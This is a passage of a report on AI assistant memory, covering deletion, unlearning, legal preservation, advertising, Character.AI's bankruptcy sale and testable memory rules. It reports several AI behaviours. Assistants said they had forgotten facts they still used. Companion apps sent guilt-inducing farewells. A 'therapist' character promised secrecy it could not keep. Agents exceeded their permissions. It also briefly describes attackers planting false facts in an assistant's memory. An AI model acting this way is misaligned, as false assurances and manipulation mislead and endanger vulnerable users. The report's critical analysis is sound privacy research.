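Claude requires fewer steps but is only for adults. By default, it would not have remembered the medication. A user who had turned on sensitive topics could delete the entry, or turn the setting off again, which would remove every sensitive item, including any allergy. They would still have to delete the chats separately. Anthropic distinguishes more clearly than OpenAI between pausing memory, which keeps existing memories, and resetting it, which permanently deletes them.

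Claude's temporary chats are also harder to misuse by accident. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, they never use existing memory, and nobody can convert them into saved chats. But they still use the personal preferences in the user's profile, so a medication listed there could affect an answer.

### Why deleted facts come back

Functional deletion means that the assistant can no longer retrieve a fact and that the fact no longer influences its answers or actions. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) demonstrated with three products that deleting the message in which the user stated the fact is often not enough. ChatGPT repeated a fact right after the user asked it to forget that fact. Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and told the user it would not retain it, but later mentioned the fact again because it was still in the chat history. Gemini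 lets users delete single messages, but its own replies still revealed the information. Jarin and colleagues' audit also found facts that survived deletion.

A conversation with Maya could work like this:

- In message 1, Maya says she takes an antidepressant, and in message 2 the assistant acknowledges it.
- In message 3 she asks why mornings are hard. In message 4 the assistant suggests that the drug may be making her drowsy.
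- Messages 5 and 6 are about trigonometry.
- In message 7 she asks for a revision timetable. In message 8 the assistant starts it at eleven "because of your medication".

If Maya deletes messages 1 and 2, anyone can still learn about the medication from messages 4 and 8. Ohrimenko therefore defines deletion by what each reply was based on. A message's dependence set contains the message itself, every reply that had it as input, every reply that had one of those replies as input, and so on:

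Dep(m) = {m} ∪ ⋃ Dep(m′)

Here m is the message to delete, and m′ stands for each reply the model wrote with m in its input. Suppose the model received message 1 when it wrote messages 2 and 4, and message 4 when it wrote message 8. Then Dep(1) is {1, 2, 4, 8}, so deleting message 1 also deletes messages 2, 4 and 8 but keeps the trigonometry.

Applying this definition to an ordinary chatbot would delete nearly everything, because each new reply usually has the previous exchange as input, and that exchange depended on the one before. Summaries cause the same problem, since they depend on every message that went into them. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, avoids this by giving the model at most five earlier messages, chosen because they resemble the new question. DeLLM also records which messages went into each reply. When the user asks to delete something, it finds the matching messages and uses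 these records to delete every reply that depended on those messages.

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM with two small OpenAI models and 100 invented people, each described in ten statements. After the model had received the statements, the user asked it to forget one. The table shows how often the models still correctly answered a question about it.

| System | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary memory, before the request | 100% | 100% |
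| Ordinary memory, after the request | 96% | 98.5% |
| DeLLM, after the request | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| No memory at all | 1% | 1.7% |

The ordinary systems had instructions to remove information when asked but almost always kept it. In another test, with longer facts about fictional authors, GPT-5 nano's accuracy on the facts rose from 89% to 95% after requests to forget them. Ohrimenko suggests that the requests repeated the facts and so brought them closer to the questions. For example, a user who types "Forget that I take antidepressants" repeats that fact to the assistant.

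DeLLM gives the model less of the history, which can lower its scores. On questions about long conversations between two people, one model scored 79% with DeLLM and 84% with the full history. The other model scored 69% and 76%. On questions about the fictional authors, DeLLM did better than the full history, probably because it left out distracting material.

A cruder method deletes every message that resembles the request. To forget as much as DeLLM, it had to delete so many messages that accuracy on the facts the user wanted to keep fell from 100% to about 26%, while DeLLM kept it at 100%. But the test questions covered only facts in the user's own messages, which DeLLM leaves alone unless they match the request, so the test could not measure the loss of useful replies, such as Maya's timetable.

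DeLLM also doesn't track links between a user's own messages. If Maya later wrote "My psychiatrist raised the dose", that message could remain and reveal much of what she wanted to delete. Ohrimenko proposes showing users the full list of messages before deleting them. For summaries, the system could record which messages each one came from and, after a deletion, write a new summary from those that remain. A company could adopt both ideas without the rest of DeLLM.

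### Data that has already trained a model

These methods work on stored text and can't remove a chat's influence from a model already trained on it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that if a user deletes a chat, the company won't use it to train future models, but the data stays in models already trained and in training runs already in progress. With the user's permission, Anthropic may also keep training data for up to five years without the user's identity attached.

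Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. If A(D) is the model trained on the dataset D, and x is Maya's chat, the aim is

U(A(D), x) ≈ A(D ∖ {x})

U is the unlearning procedure, and the right-hand side is the model the company would have got by training without the chat. Exact unlearning achieves this by retraining all or part of the model. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes full retraining as the baseline method but says it is too expensive for data that keeps changing. A company is unlikely to retrain a leading model every time a teenager deletes a chat.

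Approximate unlearning takes less computation. It adjusts the parameters to reduce the estimated influence of the data, but people may still be able to extract that data. *TRACE* (2026) presents attacks that reconstruct text after approximate unlearning. Today, a company could use unlearning to make a model less likely to repeat a fact, but it should not promise a user that the fact is gone.

The risk that a model will memorise any one chat is probably small, because models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data. However, *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models memorise emotional disclosures at higher rates. The safest approach is to keep sensitive chats out of training. A company that does train on them could at least wait 30 days first, so that users have time to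 delete disclosures they regret.

Users also need these promises to last. In July 2026, MacRumors (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised not to train on conversations that used connected health data, whatever training setting the user chose. By November 19, OpenAI's health notice allowed training on such conversations, depending on the user's settings. The notice does not specify whether this covers conversations held under the earlier promise.

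### Data the company keeps anyway

Companies also keep some data for safety after the user has deleted it. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the scores those systems gave it for up to seven. The systems might mistakenly flag someone who describes self-harm in detail. After the text is deleted, the scores could remain for another five years with no way to check them against it, which is a good reason to delete both together.

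Courts can override deletion too. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and on May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. She wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). The order covered chats on every subject, including health and self-harm.

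The court order to save ChatGPT logs applied to users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and to many businesses that build on OpenAI's models. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that it even covered temporary chats. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, and business customers whose agreements prevent OpenAI from storing their data.

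OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement the court approved on October 9, but the company had to keep most of what it had already preserved. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) exempts data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also requires OpenAI to keep preserving output from accounts linked to dozens of listed websites.

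A teenager in Texas who deleted a chat about depression in June 2025 would therefore have lost access to it while OpenAI kept a copy. In October 2025, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the data and that the company would not hand the data over "at this time". In a separate dispute in the same case, the New York Times demanded 20 million private conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

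No setting could have protected that teenager, and a company can't promise that no future court will order it to keep deleted chats. But the company can store less, since a court can't order it to preserve something it never kept. It should also tell affected users, next to the delete button, when a court order suspends deletion.

### What users believe the assistant stores

People can't use these controls well if they misunderstand what the assistant stores. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China aged 19 to 27. Some thought memory ended when they closed the chat, which would give them no reason to look for a delete button. Others thought their conversations went straight into the model's training data. A third group correctly said that the assistant selects or summarises information. Many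 said they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026). The participants were often unsure or mistaken about what companies collect, share and delete. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes a user who believed that ChatGPT hides deleted conversations instead of deleting them, which is roughly true for up to 30 days.

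Even careful users may not know whether they have removed something from the assistant's memory. In the study by Xu and colleagues, one participant deleted both the memory and the conversation to "cover my bases" but still wasn't sure whether the AI could use the content. Another tested whether the assistant could recall what it was supposed to forget. Many participants just asked the assistant to forget, so that request needs to work. The assistant should reply with something like "I deleted the saved note. Two chats still mention it. Do you want to delete them too?"

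Kwesi and colleagues asked 354 American adults who use chatbots for emotional support to rate privacy controls in imagined situations. Options to delete data had the largest positive effect on ratings, ahead of more technical protections such as processing on the user's own device, though many participants doubted that deletion would work as promised. Participants recognised that an extra login check would protect them, but said it would make them less willing to use the chatbot because it would get in the way when they felt vulnerable. The study measured attitudes to these controls, not whether people in a crisis would manage to use them.

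People in a crisis may also delete something they need, such as a safety plan, and OpenAI can't restore a deleted chat. A company could hide deleted items immediately, stop the assistant from using them, and let the user restore them for seven days. This would fit within the 30 days that OpenAI already allows itself to finish deleting a chat. Users who fear that someone else will find the deleted items should be able to skip the seven days.

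No study appears to have tested deletion controls with 13-year-olds. *LLMs and Childhood Safety* (2025) reports that children aged 6 to 12 tend to see chatbots as friends or trusted adults. A child who thinks this way would probably try asking the chatbot to keep a secret before looking through its settings. The controls for young teenagers should therefore work within the chat and use short sentences. The assistant should never reply "I've forgotten it" while a copy remains.

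### Deletion on request or automatic expiry

Deletion on request leaves the decision to the user, who knows best which facts still matter. But it protects only people who know what the assistant has stored and remember to delete it. Automatic expiry also protects everyone else, and it reduces what a thief could steal or a court could order disclosed. However, it can remove something useful without the user noticing.

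Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, and users can choose a shorter or longer period. One limit for everything is easy to understand, but 18 months is a long time to keep a teenager's account of a family crisis.

Some developers let memories fade instead. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of open-source companions and assistants, describes one memory system that works this way. A common formula comes from research on human forgetting:

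R = e^(−t/S)

R is the strength of a memory, t is the time since it last came up, and S is its stability, which grows each time the subject returns. This would preserve the wrong facts, because a nut allergy that a user mentions once would fade, while a painful subject they raise every night would become almost permanent.

It is better to set the retention period by how quickly the fact becomes false and how much harm losing or keeping it would do. The schedule below extends the periods suggested for Maya to other items, and these new periods are untested judgements too. It assumes that the company may lawfully store each item and that the user hasn't deleted it sooner.

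| Item | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy or access need | No expiry; ask once a year whether it is correct | The user may rely on it, so losing it silently could be dangerous |
| Long-term medicine | Ask after three months; until the user confirms it, don't rely on it | Drugs and doses change |
| Short course of medicine | Last day of the course | The note is false after that |
| Passing mood, if the user asks to save it | 7 days | It soon stops being true |
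| Trouble at home | 30 days | The situation may have changed, and the user can renew the note |
| Sexual orientation, saved on request | No expiry; remind the user after three months | The fact may stay true, but the people who can see the user's phone may change |
| School or work project | 30 days after the deadline | This leaves time for corrections |
| Transcript | 12 months after the last message, with a month's warning | A student can return to work from the same school year |
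| Safety summary | 30 days | This covers the month of highest risk in the hospital studies |
| Log of deletions | 30 days, without the deleted text | Engineers can trace a fault without keeping the secret |

Chat transcripts last longer than most of the notes in this schedule, so an expired note could return. If "Home is stressful at the moment" expires after 30 days, the background process that updates the memory summary might find the old chat and write the note again. The company should mark the messages an expired note was based on so that this process skips them. The user should still be able to open the chat and read it.

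## Who could misuse a remembered disclosure

Deletion and expiry shorten the time a disclosure is exposed, but until it is gone, other people may be able to reach it. These could include someone with the user's phone, the company that runs the assistant, a court or police force, an outside attacker, or a later owner of the company. A parent whose account is linked to the user's is a separate case, because OpenAI's parental controls don't show parents what the assistant remembers. Another separate case is the recipient of a letter in which the assistant wrongly includes a private fact.

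### Someone with the user's phone or password

The person most likely to misuse a disclosure may well be someone the user knows. *Snooping on Mobile Phones* (Marques, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2016) estimated that one in five American adults had looked through another person's phone without permission in the past year. The survey was designed so that nobody had to admit snooping directly. It was especially common among young people.

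Misusing a remembered disclosure takes no technical skill. *"A Stalker's Paradise"* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) draws on interviews with 89 people, some of them survivors of partner abuse and others professionals who help survivors. Abusers often used ordinary apps just as any user would, after guessing or demanding a password or setting up the device themselves. The study predates chatbots with memory, which make this kind of spying even easier. A jealous partner can type "What do you know about me?" into the victim's ChatGPT account and read the answer in seconds.

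An assistant should therefore ask for a fingerprint, face scan or password before it opens the memory page or answers a broad question like that one. The adults surveyed by Kwesi and colleagues disliked extra login checks when they felt vulnerable, so starting a chat should not require one. The check should cover the whole memory page, whether or not it contains anything sensitive, because if only sensitive notes were locked, a partner could see that they exist. Notifications should never mention a remembered sensitive fact, since anyone nearby can read a lock screen.

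These measures would stop a classmate who picks up Maya's phone for a minute, but not a parent who knows her passcode or a partner who can frighten someone into unlocking their phone. The only reliable protection against such a parent or partner is for the assistant not to keep the note.

### The company's advertising

The company that runs the assistant already has access to what users disclose. ChatGPT shows ads to adults on its Free and Go plans. By default, it chooses them based on the current question and the user's rough location and device, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*. If ad personalisation is on, ChatGPT can also use past chats and memories, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI’s public pages still show ChatGPT ads as a U.S. test*. OpenAI promises not to share chats with advertisers or sell users' data to them.

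According to Cornelißen's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026), OpenAI relies on consent for personalised ads in the EU and on its own legitimate interests for general ads, which still use the subject of the current chat.

Meta set out its rules in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (2025). The table compares OpenAI's current rules with those that Meta and Google had published by the end of 2025.

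| Company | Use of chats to choose ads | Sensitive subjects | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Current chat; past chats and memories if personalisation is on | No ads near personal health, mental health or politics | No ads |
| Meta | Chats with Meta AI since December 2025, with no opt-out; not in the EU or UK at launch | No ads based on chats about health, sexual orientation, religion, politics or ethnic origin | Only age and location used to choose ads |
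| Google | Gemini chats not used; users to be told if this changes | No personalised ads based on health, sexual orientation, religion or race | No personalised ads |

The rule on sensitive subjects on OpenAI's help page about ads governs where an ad can appear. By itself, it doesn't stop a remembered illness from influencing an ad in a chat about mattresses. Meta's rule is better here because it limits what the company can use to choose the ad, but its list doesn't include loneliness, grief or trouble at home. A company could follow Meta's rule and still use a note like Maya's "Home is stressful at the moment" to decide when she might want to buy something.

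The Blaze reported that OpenAI promised not to show ads to users who are under 18 or who it believes are under 18. A 13-year-old whose account lists her age as 19 could still see ads if the age prediction fails, as it did in the Youth AI Safety Institute's test.

The rules also change quickly. According to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI revised its ad rules four times between March and August 2026 and now accepts some health and finance ads. OpenAI updated its *Ad policies* again on November 20. A user who told ChatGPT about an illness in January could not have known which rules would apply by December.

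The safest rule is to keep everything in memory, including saved memories, summaries and safety notes, out of the advertising system. If a company wants an exception, it should ask for consent separately from consent to memory, because a user who wants the assistant to remember her wheelchair has not asked to see ads for wheelchairs. Sensitive facts should stay out even if the user consents.

### Prompts to keep talking

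A company can also profit from a disclosure by using it to prolong a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. The companion answered 37% of them with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with American adults, such messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Many people stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

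The study did not test memory, but memory could make these messages more effective. A companion that had stored a lonely teenager's disclosure could replace the generic "Are you leaving already?" with "You said nobody at home listens to you."

An assistant should therefore not mention a remembered sensitive fact in an unprompted message or when the user is trying to leave. A reasonable exception is a reminder the user asked for, such as when to take a medicine. The assistant should also still ask whether someone is safe if they have just written that they want to die.

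### Courts and police

A valid warrant or court order can force a company to hand over whatever it still holds. In Nebraska in 2022, police got a warrant for a 17-year-old girl's Facebook messages, and Meta gave them her conversation with her mother about abortion pills. A court later sentenced the daughter to 90 days in jail and her mother to two years in prison. If the girl had asked a chatbot about the pills, prosecutors could have used the transcript as evidence too.

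Police already request chatbot data. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it called the first known American warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, in an investigation of a child-abuse website. OpenAI had received 71 government requests in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts. That was very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but the number has probably grown since. OpenAI also refers some conversations to the police if its reviewers believe a user is about to seriously hurt someone else.

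The law protects what people tell their lawyers, and often what they tell their therapists, but it gives conversations with a chatbot no similar privilege. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York let prosecutors use documents that a man accused of fraud had prepared with Claude while planning his defence. One of the judge's reasons was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to the authorities. In a civil case such as a custody dispute, one parent's lawyer could also demand the other parent's chats about drinking or depression.

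A company can challenge requests that are too broad, tell users about them when the law allows, and publish how many it receives. But it can't refuse a valid order, and a court can suspend deletion, as one did in the New York Times case. The memory rules that help most are short retention periods and notes without labels. A label like "drug user" could mislead a prosecutor if it came from a question about the user's brother.

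### Outside attackers

The theft of therapy records from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics, shows what an attacker can do with sensitive disclosures. In 2020, the thief demanded a ransom from the company for the records of about 33,000 patients. When it didn't pay, he emailed patients, asking each for about €200 to keep their notes off the internet. Some patients had been children when they went to therapy. A Finnish court sent him to prison in 2024, but that couldn't undo the publication of patients' notes.

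An assistant's memory would be useful for the same kind of blackmail, since it holds similar secrets about far more people. Mistakes can also expose that memory. Futurism has reported that Character.AI, a chatbot platform, appears to have accidentally let some users see other people's chat histories.

Pulipaka and colleagues showed that attackers can also plant false facts about a user in an assistant's memory, and that these often influence what the assistant does later. A false note that someone no longer has a nut allergy could do more harm than the theft of a true note about the allergy. An assistant should therefore save health facts only from what the user tells it directly or from sources the user has chosen for that purpose.

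Encryption, strict limits on staff access and quick detection all make theft harder. Expiry limits what a thief can take if they fail.

### A later owner: the sale of Character.AI

People can trust a company with a secret and later find that another company owns it. This is now happening at Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, some of which pose as therapists or doctors.

Character Technologies, the company behind it, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Chapter 11 lets a company sell its assets under a court's supervision. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). At least seven families had sued it over suicides or other harm to users'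 mental health.

*Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the assets up for auction included private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The planned sale also covered users' IP addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it had flagged.

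#### What the chatbots promised

Consumer groups tested whether a character posing as a therapist would keep a secret. It replied, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). In another reply, the chatbot said it would share nothing "without your explicit permission" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

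The privacy policy stated that the company did not sell personal information "for monetary consideration" (Constantin, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, 2026). But another clause let the company disclose "certain information" to a buyer during a sale of its assets (Bot Mutiny, *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale*, 2026). The company updated the policy on July 1, when it was apparently already trying to sell its assets.

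The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, called the policy ambiguous because it mentioned disclosing personal information but not selling or transferring it. A careful reader could not have been sure what would happen to their chats, and a 14-year-old who asked the "therapist" would have got the wrong answer.

The privacy policy's wording mattered in court because US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if the company's policy promised not to transfer it. Such a sale must either fit the policy or go through a review that includes a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the judge. Character Technologies argued that its policy permitted the sale, so the law did not require an ombudsman. Under that reading, a company that promises its users less faces fewer restrictions on selling their data. The company was still willing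 to accept an ombudsman in some circumstances.

#### The states' objections

On October 14, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia listed nine conditions for any buyer of Character.ai, including effective age checks, the removal of characters posing as therapists and doctors, and no training on chats beyond what users had agreed to (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). The standard contract that Character.ai filed for buyers on November 5 contained none of these conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*).

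The states had more success in getting an ombudsman appointed. On October 30, Judge Brendan Shannon only encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). Nguyen (2026) announced in *Keeping Kids Safe* on November 18 that the judge had since ordered the appointment and that the US Trustee had chosen Lucy Thomson, a data-privacy expert. She can advise the judge on how a sale would affect users' privacy, but he makes the decision.

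The company had accepted an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm set up one day earlier. According to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026), the proposed contract would not require the buyer to honour users' requests to delete their data. Forty-two attorneys general objected and wanted the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information.

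It also wanted to exclude models trained on that data. There is a precedent. In 2022, the FTC obtained an order requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models built with data they had collected from children under 13.

The judge allowed Smirks and Pangs to open the auction on condition that the company reveal its backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

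#### The auction and the hearing

Smirks and Pangs won the Character.ai auction. On December 2, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) put the winning bid at over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International. Disney will pay another $20 million to license some of Character.ai's technology, but not the app or the chats.

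The company insists that it is not selling to a data broker. The buyer plans to keep the platform running, and the chats will move with it so that users can keep their accounts and characters. The company will not transfer the accounts of users under 18 or any data associated with them.

Leaving out minors' accounts is a major improvement on the terms the states objected to, but some children's disclosures could still reach the buyer. The exclusion presumably depends on the ages the company has on record, so it could miss a 13-year-old who registered as an adult. It may also miss what a 19-year-old wrote at 16, although the states had asked for protection for any chat written by a minor. The buyer will also get the company's AI models, which may have been trained on minors' chats, even if the chats themselves are not transferred.

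The sale was not final as of December 5, 2026. Judge Shannon will consider it at a hearing on December 7 and 8, and if he approves it, the company expects to complete it around December 31.

The company could ask users before transferring their chats, though it is right that many would be upset to lose years of stories and characters. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in before a buyer receives their data. Under contextual integrity, a new owner is a new recipient, so the old agreement doesn't settle whether the buyer should have the chats. A company could give users 60 days to move their accounts, then delete the chats of everyone who had not replied. The buyer would pay less, which is probably why sellers don't offer this.

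Companies should make such rules while they are still solvent, because a bankrupt company has to raise money for its creditors. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the privacy group EPIC, is quoted in its *AI Weekly* calling bankruptcy a way to escape privacy obligations "free of charge". A chatbot should also answer questions about secrecy with fixed wording that matches the privacy policy, including what happens if the company is sold, and should never make up a promise.

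### Why a short profile is more dangerous than a transcript

Active users of Character.AI spend an average of two hours a day on the platform, or about 730 hours of conversation a year. Almost nobody would read that much, but a risk score takes a second to read, and a buyer could use it to sort millions of accounts.

A profile is easier for nearly anyone to misuse than the conversations it summarizes. A partner can photograph one screen of notes while the user is out of the room, and an advertising system can act on the word "depressed" without interpreting any conversation. The profile also leaves out the circumstances that might make a reader doubt it.

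However, AI is making transcripts easier to misuse. A company, police force or thief with a language model can turn thousands of messages into a profile in minutes. Transcripts also contain enough detail to identify people even without their names. Deleting a saved memory while keeping the chat therefore protects Maya well against a curious classmate, but much less against a buyer with her whole chat history. For facts that could do serious harm, the assistant's company needs to limit both the saved memory and the transcript.

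### Harms that access controls cannot prevent

Access controls protect a record well against people who have no right to open it, but much less well against someone who has that right, obtains it later or can force the user to cooperate.

| Who gains access | What access controls can prevent | What only not keeping the data prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Partner, parent or classmate | A quick look at an unlocked phone | Reading by someone who knows the passcode or forces the user to unlock it |
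| The company | Use of memory by advertising systems and curious staff | Use under a policy that the company changes later |
| Courts and police | Informal requests and orders that are too broad | Disclosure under a valid order |
| Outside attackers | Most attempts at theft | Exposure in a theft that succeeds |
| A later owner | Transfer without consent, if the court enforces the limits | Use by a buyer whom the court allows to have the data |

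A company can encrypt stored chats with a key that only the user controls, as Proton, a Swiss privacy company, does for its assistant Lumo. The company then can't read the chats, sell them in readable form or hand over their contents. But users who lose the key can no longer read their chats, and reviewers can't check the chats for signs of danger to a child. Encryption also doesn't stop a partner who has the user's unlocked phone from reading them.

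Access controls are enough to protect the note about diagrams, since little would happen to Maya if they failed. They are probably enough for the note about her medication too, if she asked the assistant to remember it and understands the risk. Information about her sexuality and her brother's rehab needs more protection, so the company should make it easy for her to delete the chats about these topics as well as any notes.

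A safety note after a recent episode of self-harm is the hardest case, because the user could die if the assistant forgets it. The company should keep the note for the 30 days, allow only the safety system and the reviewers who need it to open it, and never turn it into a risk score. It should also promise in advance to delete all such notes before any sale and to let the buyer's system start again without them.

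## Writing the rules so that they can be tested

Two careful people could still apply these decisions differently. Given the rule "Save a sensitive fact only if the user asks," they might disagree about whether "Remember I told you I was on antidepressants?" is a request. A company therefore needs a specification, meaning rules precise enough that a tester can tell, without asking whoever wrote them, whether the assistant broke one.

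### What the companies have published

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October 29, 2026 version adds a subsection, "Consider context carefully", on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, describes its rules in more detail.

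Several of these rules are easy to check. For example, if a user has told the model that she is pregnant, a draft to her colleagues must not reveal it. A tester can add that fact to the model's memory, ask for the draft and check whether it reveals the pregnancy. The model also must not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, or claim to have deleted something when it doesn't know whether it has. A tester can check both rules by looking at what is in the memory store.

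Other sentences are too vague. "It should not use or mention context merely because it is available" is good advice, but a tester could rarely prove that the model had no other reason. The model should also weigh the benefit of using a fact against risks such as the fact being out of date, but KIberblick reports no threshold. Another aim is that users should never have to wonder whether personalisation made an answer worse. This describes a user's state of mind, but a company could make it testable by producing each answer with and without memory and asking people to compare the two blind.

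Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of the new examples because their answers are too obvious to help with difficult cases. The pregnancy example seems to have this problem, since hardly anyone thinks colleagues should learn of a pregnancy from a status report. The case would be harder if the user asked for an email to her manager about moving a business trip planned for her eighth month. The pregnancy is then the reason for the email, and a tester would need to know whether the assistant may mention it or must ask her first.

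A rule's rank matters as much as its wording. OpenAI (2025) set out five levels of authority in an earlier version of the Spec, and Mowshowitz reports that they are essentially unchanged:

1. root rules, which nobody can override;
2. system rules, which only OpenAI can set and which may vary with a user's age;
3. instructions from developers who build on the model;
4. instructions from users;
5. guidelines, which can give way to hints in the context, including the user's history.

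What the assistant remembers could override a memory rule set at the lowest level. If Maya had often talked openly about her sexuality, the model might treat that history as permission to mention it in a draft. A default that keeps sensitive facts out of letters should therefore be set at the user level, where only an explicit instruction can change it. A rule that keeps a safety note even after the user asks the assistant to forget it should be set at the system level, which users can't override.

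The same version contains the sentence "We are committed to safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI." It is hard to think of an answer that would clearly break this commitment. The under-18 section is similarly vague. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), it guides ChatGPT towards a "safe, age-appropriate experience" for users aged 13 to 17.

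Other parts of that section are much more precise. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* quotes rules that the model should not "claim consciousness or sentience" to a teenager or suggest that it has personal feelings for them. In the Institute's tests, ChatGPT still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person. But the quoted rules are about relationships and roleplay, so they don't determine whether ChatGPT may save a 14-year-old's account of self-harm.

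Anthropic's ban on saving government identity numbers is one of the clearest published memory rules, because a single saved passport number would break it. Anthropic's list of topics that Claude leaves out by default is also fairly clear, except for the phrase "other similar areas". Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should act and why. As Mowshowitz notes, it emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI relies more on rules. A description of good character is probably harder to test than a ban on saving passport numbers.

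Even a precise rule only states how a model is meant to behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", so someone still has to test whether they follow it.

### A template for one rule

A complete memory rule specifies nine things:

1. the type of disclosure, with examples that just qualify and examples that just miss;
2. whose fact it is, the user's or a third party's;
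3. what triggers saving, including phrases that do not count as a request;
4. the wording allowed in the note;
5. how long the note lasts and what happens then;
6. which answers the fact may influence and which may mention it;
7. who can see the note;
8. how the user or the company deletes it, including any copies;
9. what prevails if this rule conflicts with another.

The second item is easy to overlook. One participant told Xu and colleagues that a category called "personal identifying" could make users think only of information about themselves and forget about other people's.

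For the sixth item, a company could start from Tonni's settings for whether the assistant may state a fact and whether it may use the fact in recommendations. A third setting controls whether the assistant may treat the fact as a lasting preference. No version of the rule allows the assistant to apply the fact to another person or infer a personality trait from it.

Settings that depend on one another make a rule harder to test. In Tonni's basic version, an explicit preference has 12 possible rules, and four test requests are enough to tell them apart. Tonni then added settings such as an expiry date and permission to pass the fact to one other person, and made several permissions depend on whether the assistant could state the fact at all. That produced 77 possible rules, which took nine requests to tell apart with a fixed list of tests. A company should avoid making one setting depend on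 another unless it has a good reason.

If the entry for any of the nine items tells the assistant to ask the user, it also needs to specify when to ask, what to ask, and what to do if the user doesn't reply. Tonni cites a study by Yan of AI agents that exceeded their permissions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked less of this behaviour than reviewing each action did, because most of the rules only told the agent to ask.

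### Rewriting one vague rule

Consider the rule "Avoid remembering sensitive information", which resembles the promise OpenAI removed from its help page. "Avoid" doesn't set a limit on failures. "Remembering" could refer to saved memories, the memory summary or the transcript. "Sensitive" might or might not include the name of Maya's girlfriend. A testable version could read:

> The assistant must not add anything to saved memories or the memory summary if an ordinary reader could learn from it about the user's health, sexuality or self-harm, unless the user has asked the assistant in the current conversation to remember that fact. Asking what the assistant remembers does not count as a request. Saying yes to the assistant's question counts as a request only if the question named the fact. The assistant must not save information about another person's illness, addiction or self-harm, even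 on request, unless the user is responsible for that person's care. If it is unclear whether the user made a request, the assistant saves nothing. Transcripts and safety notes have separate rules.

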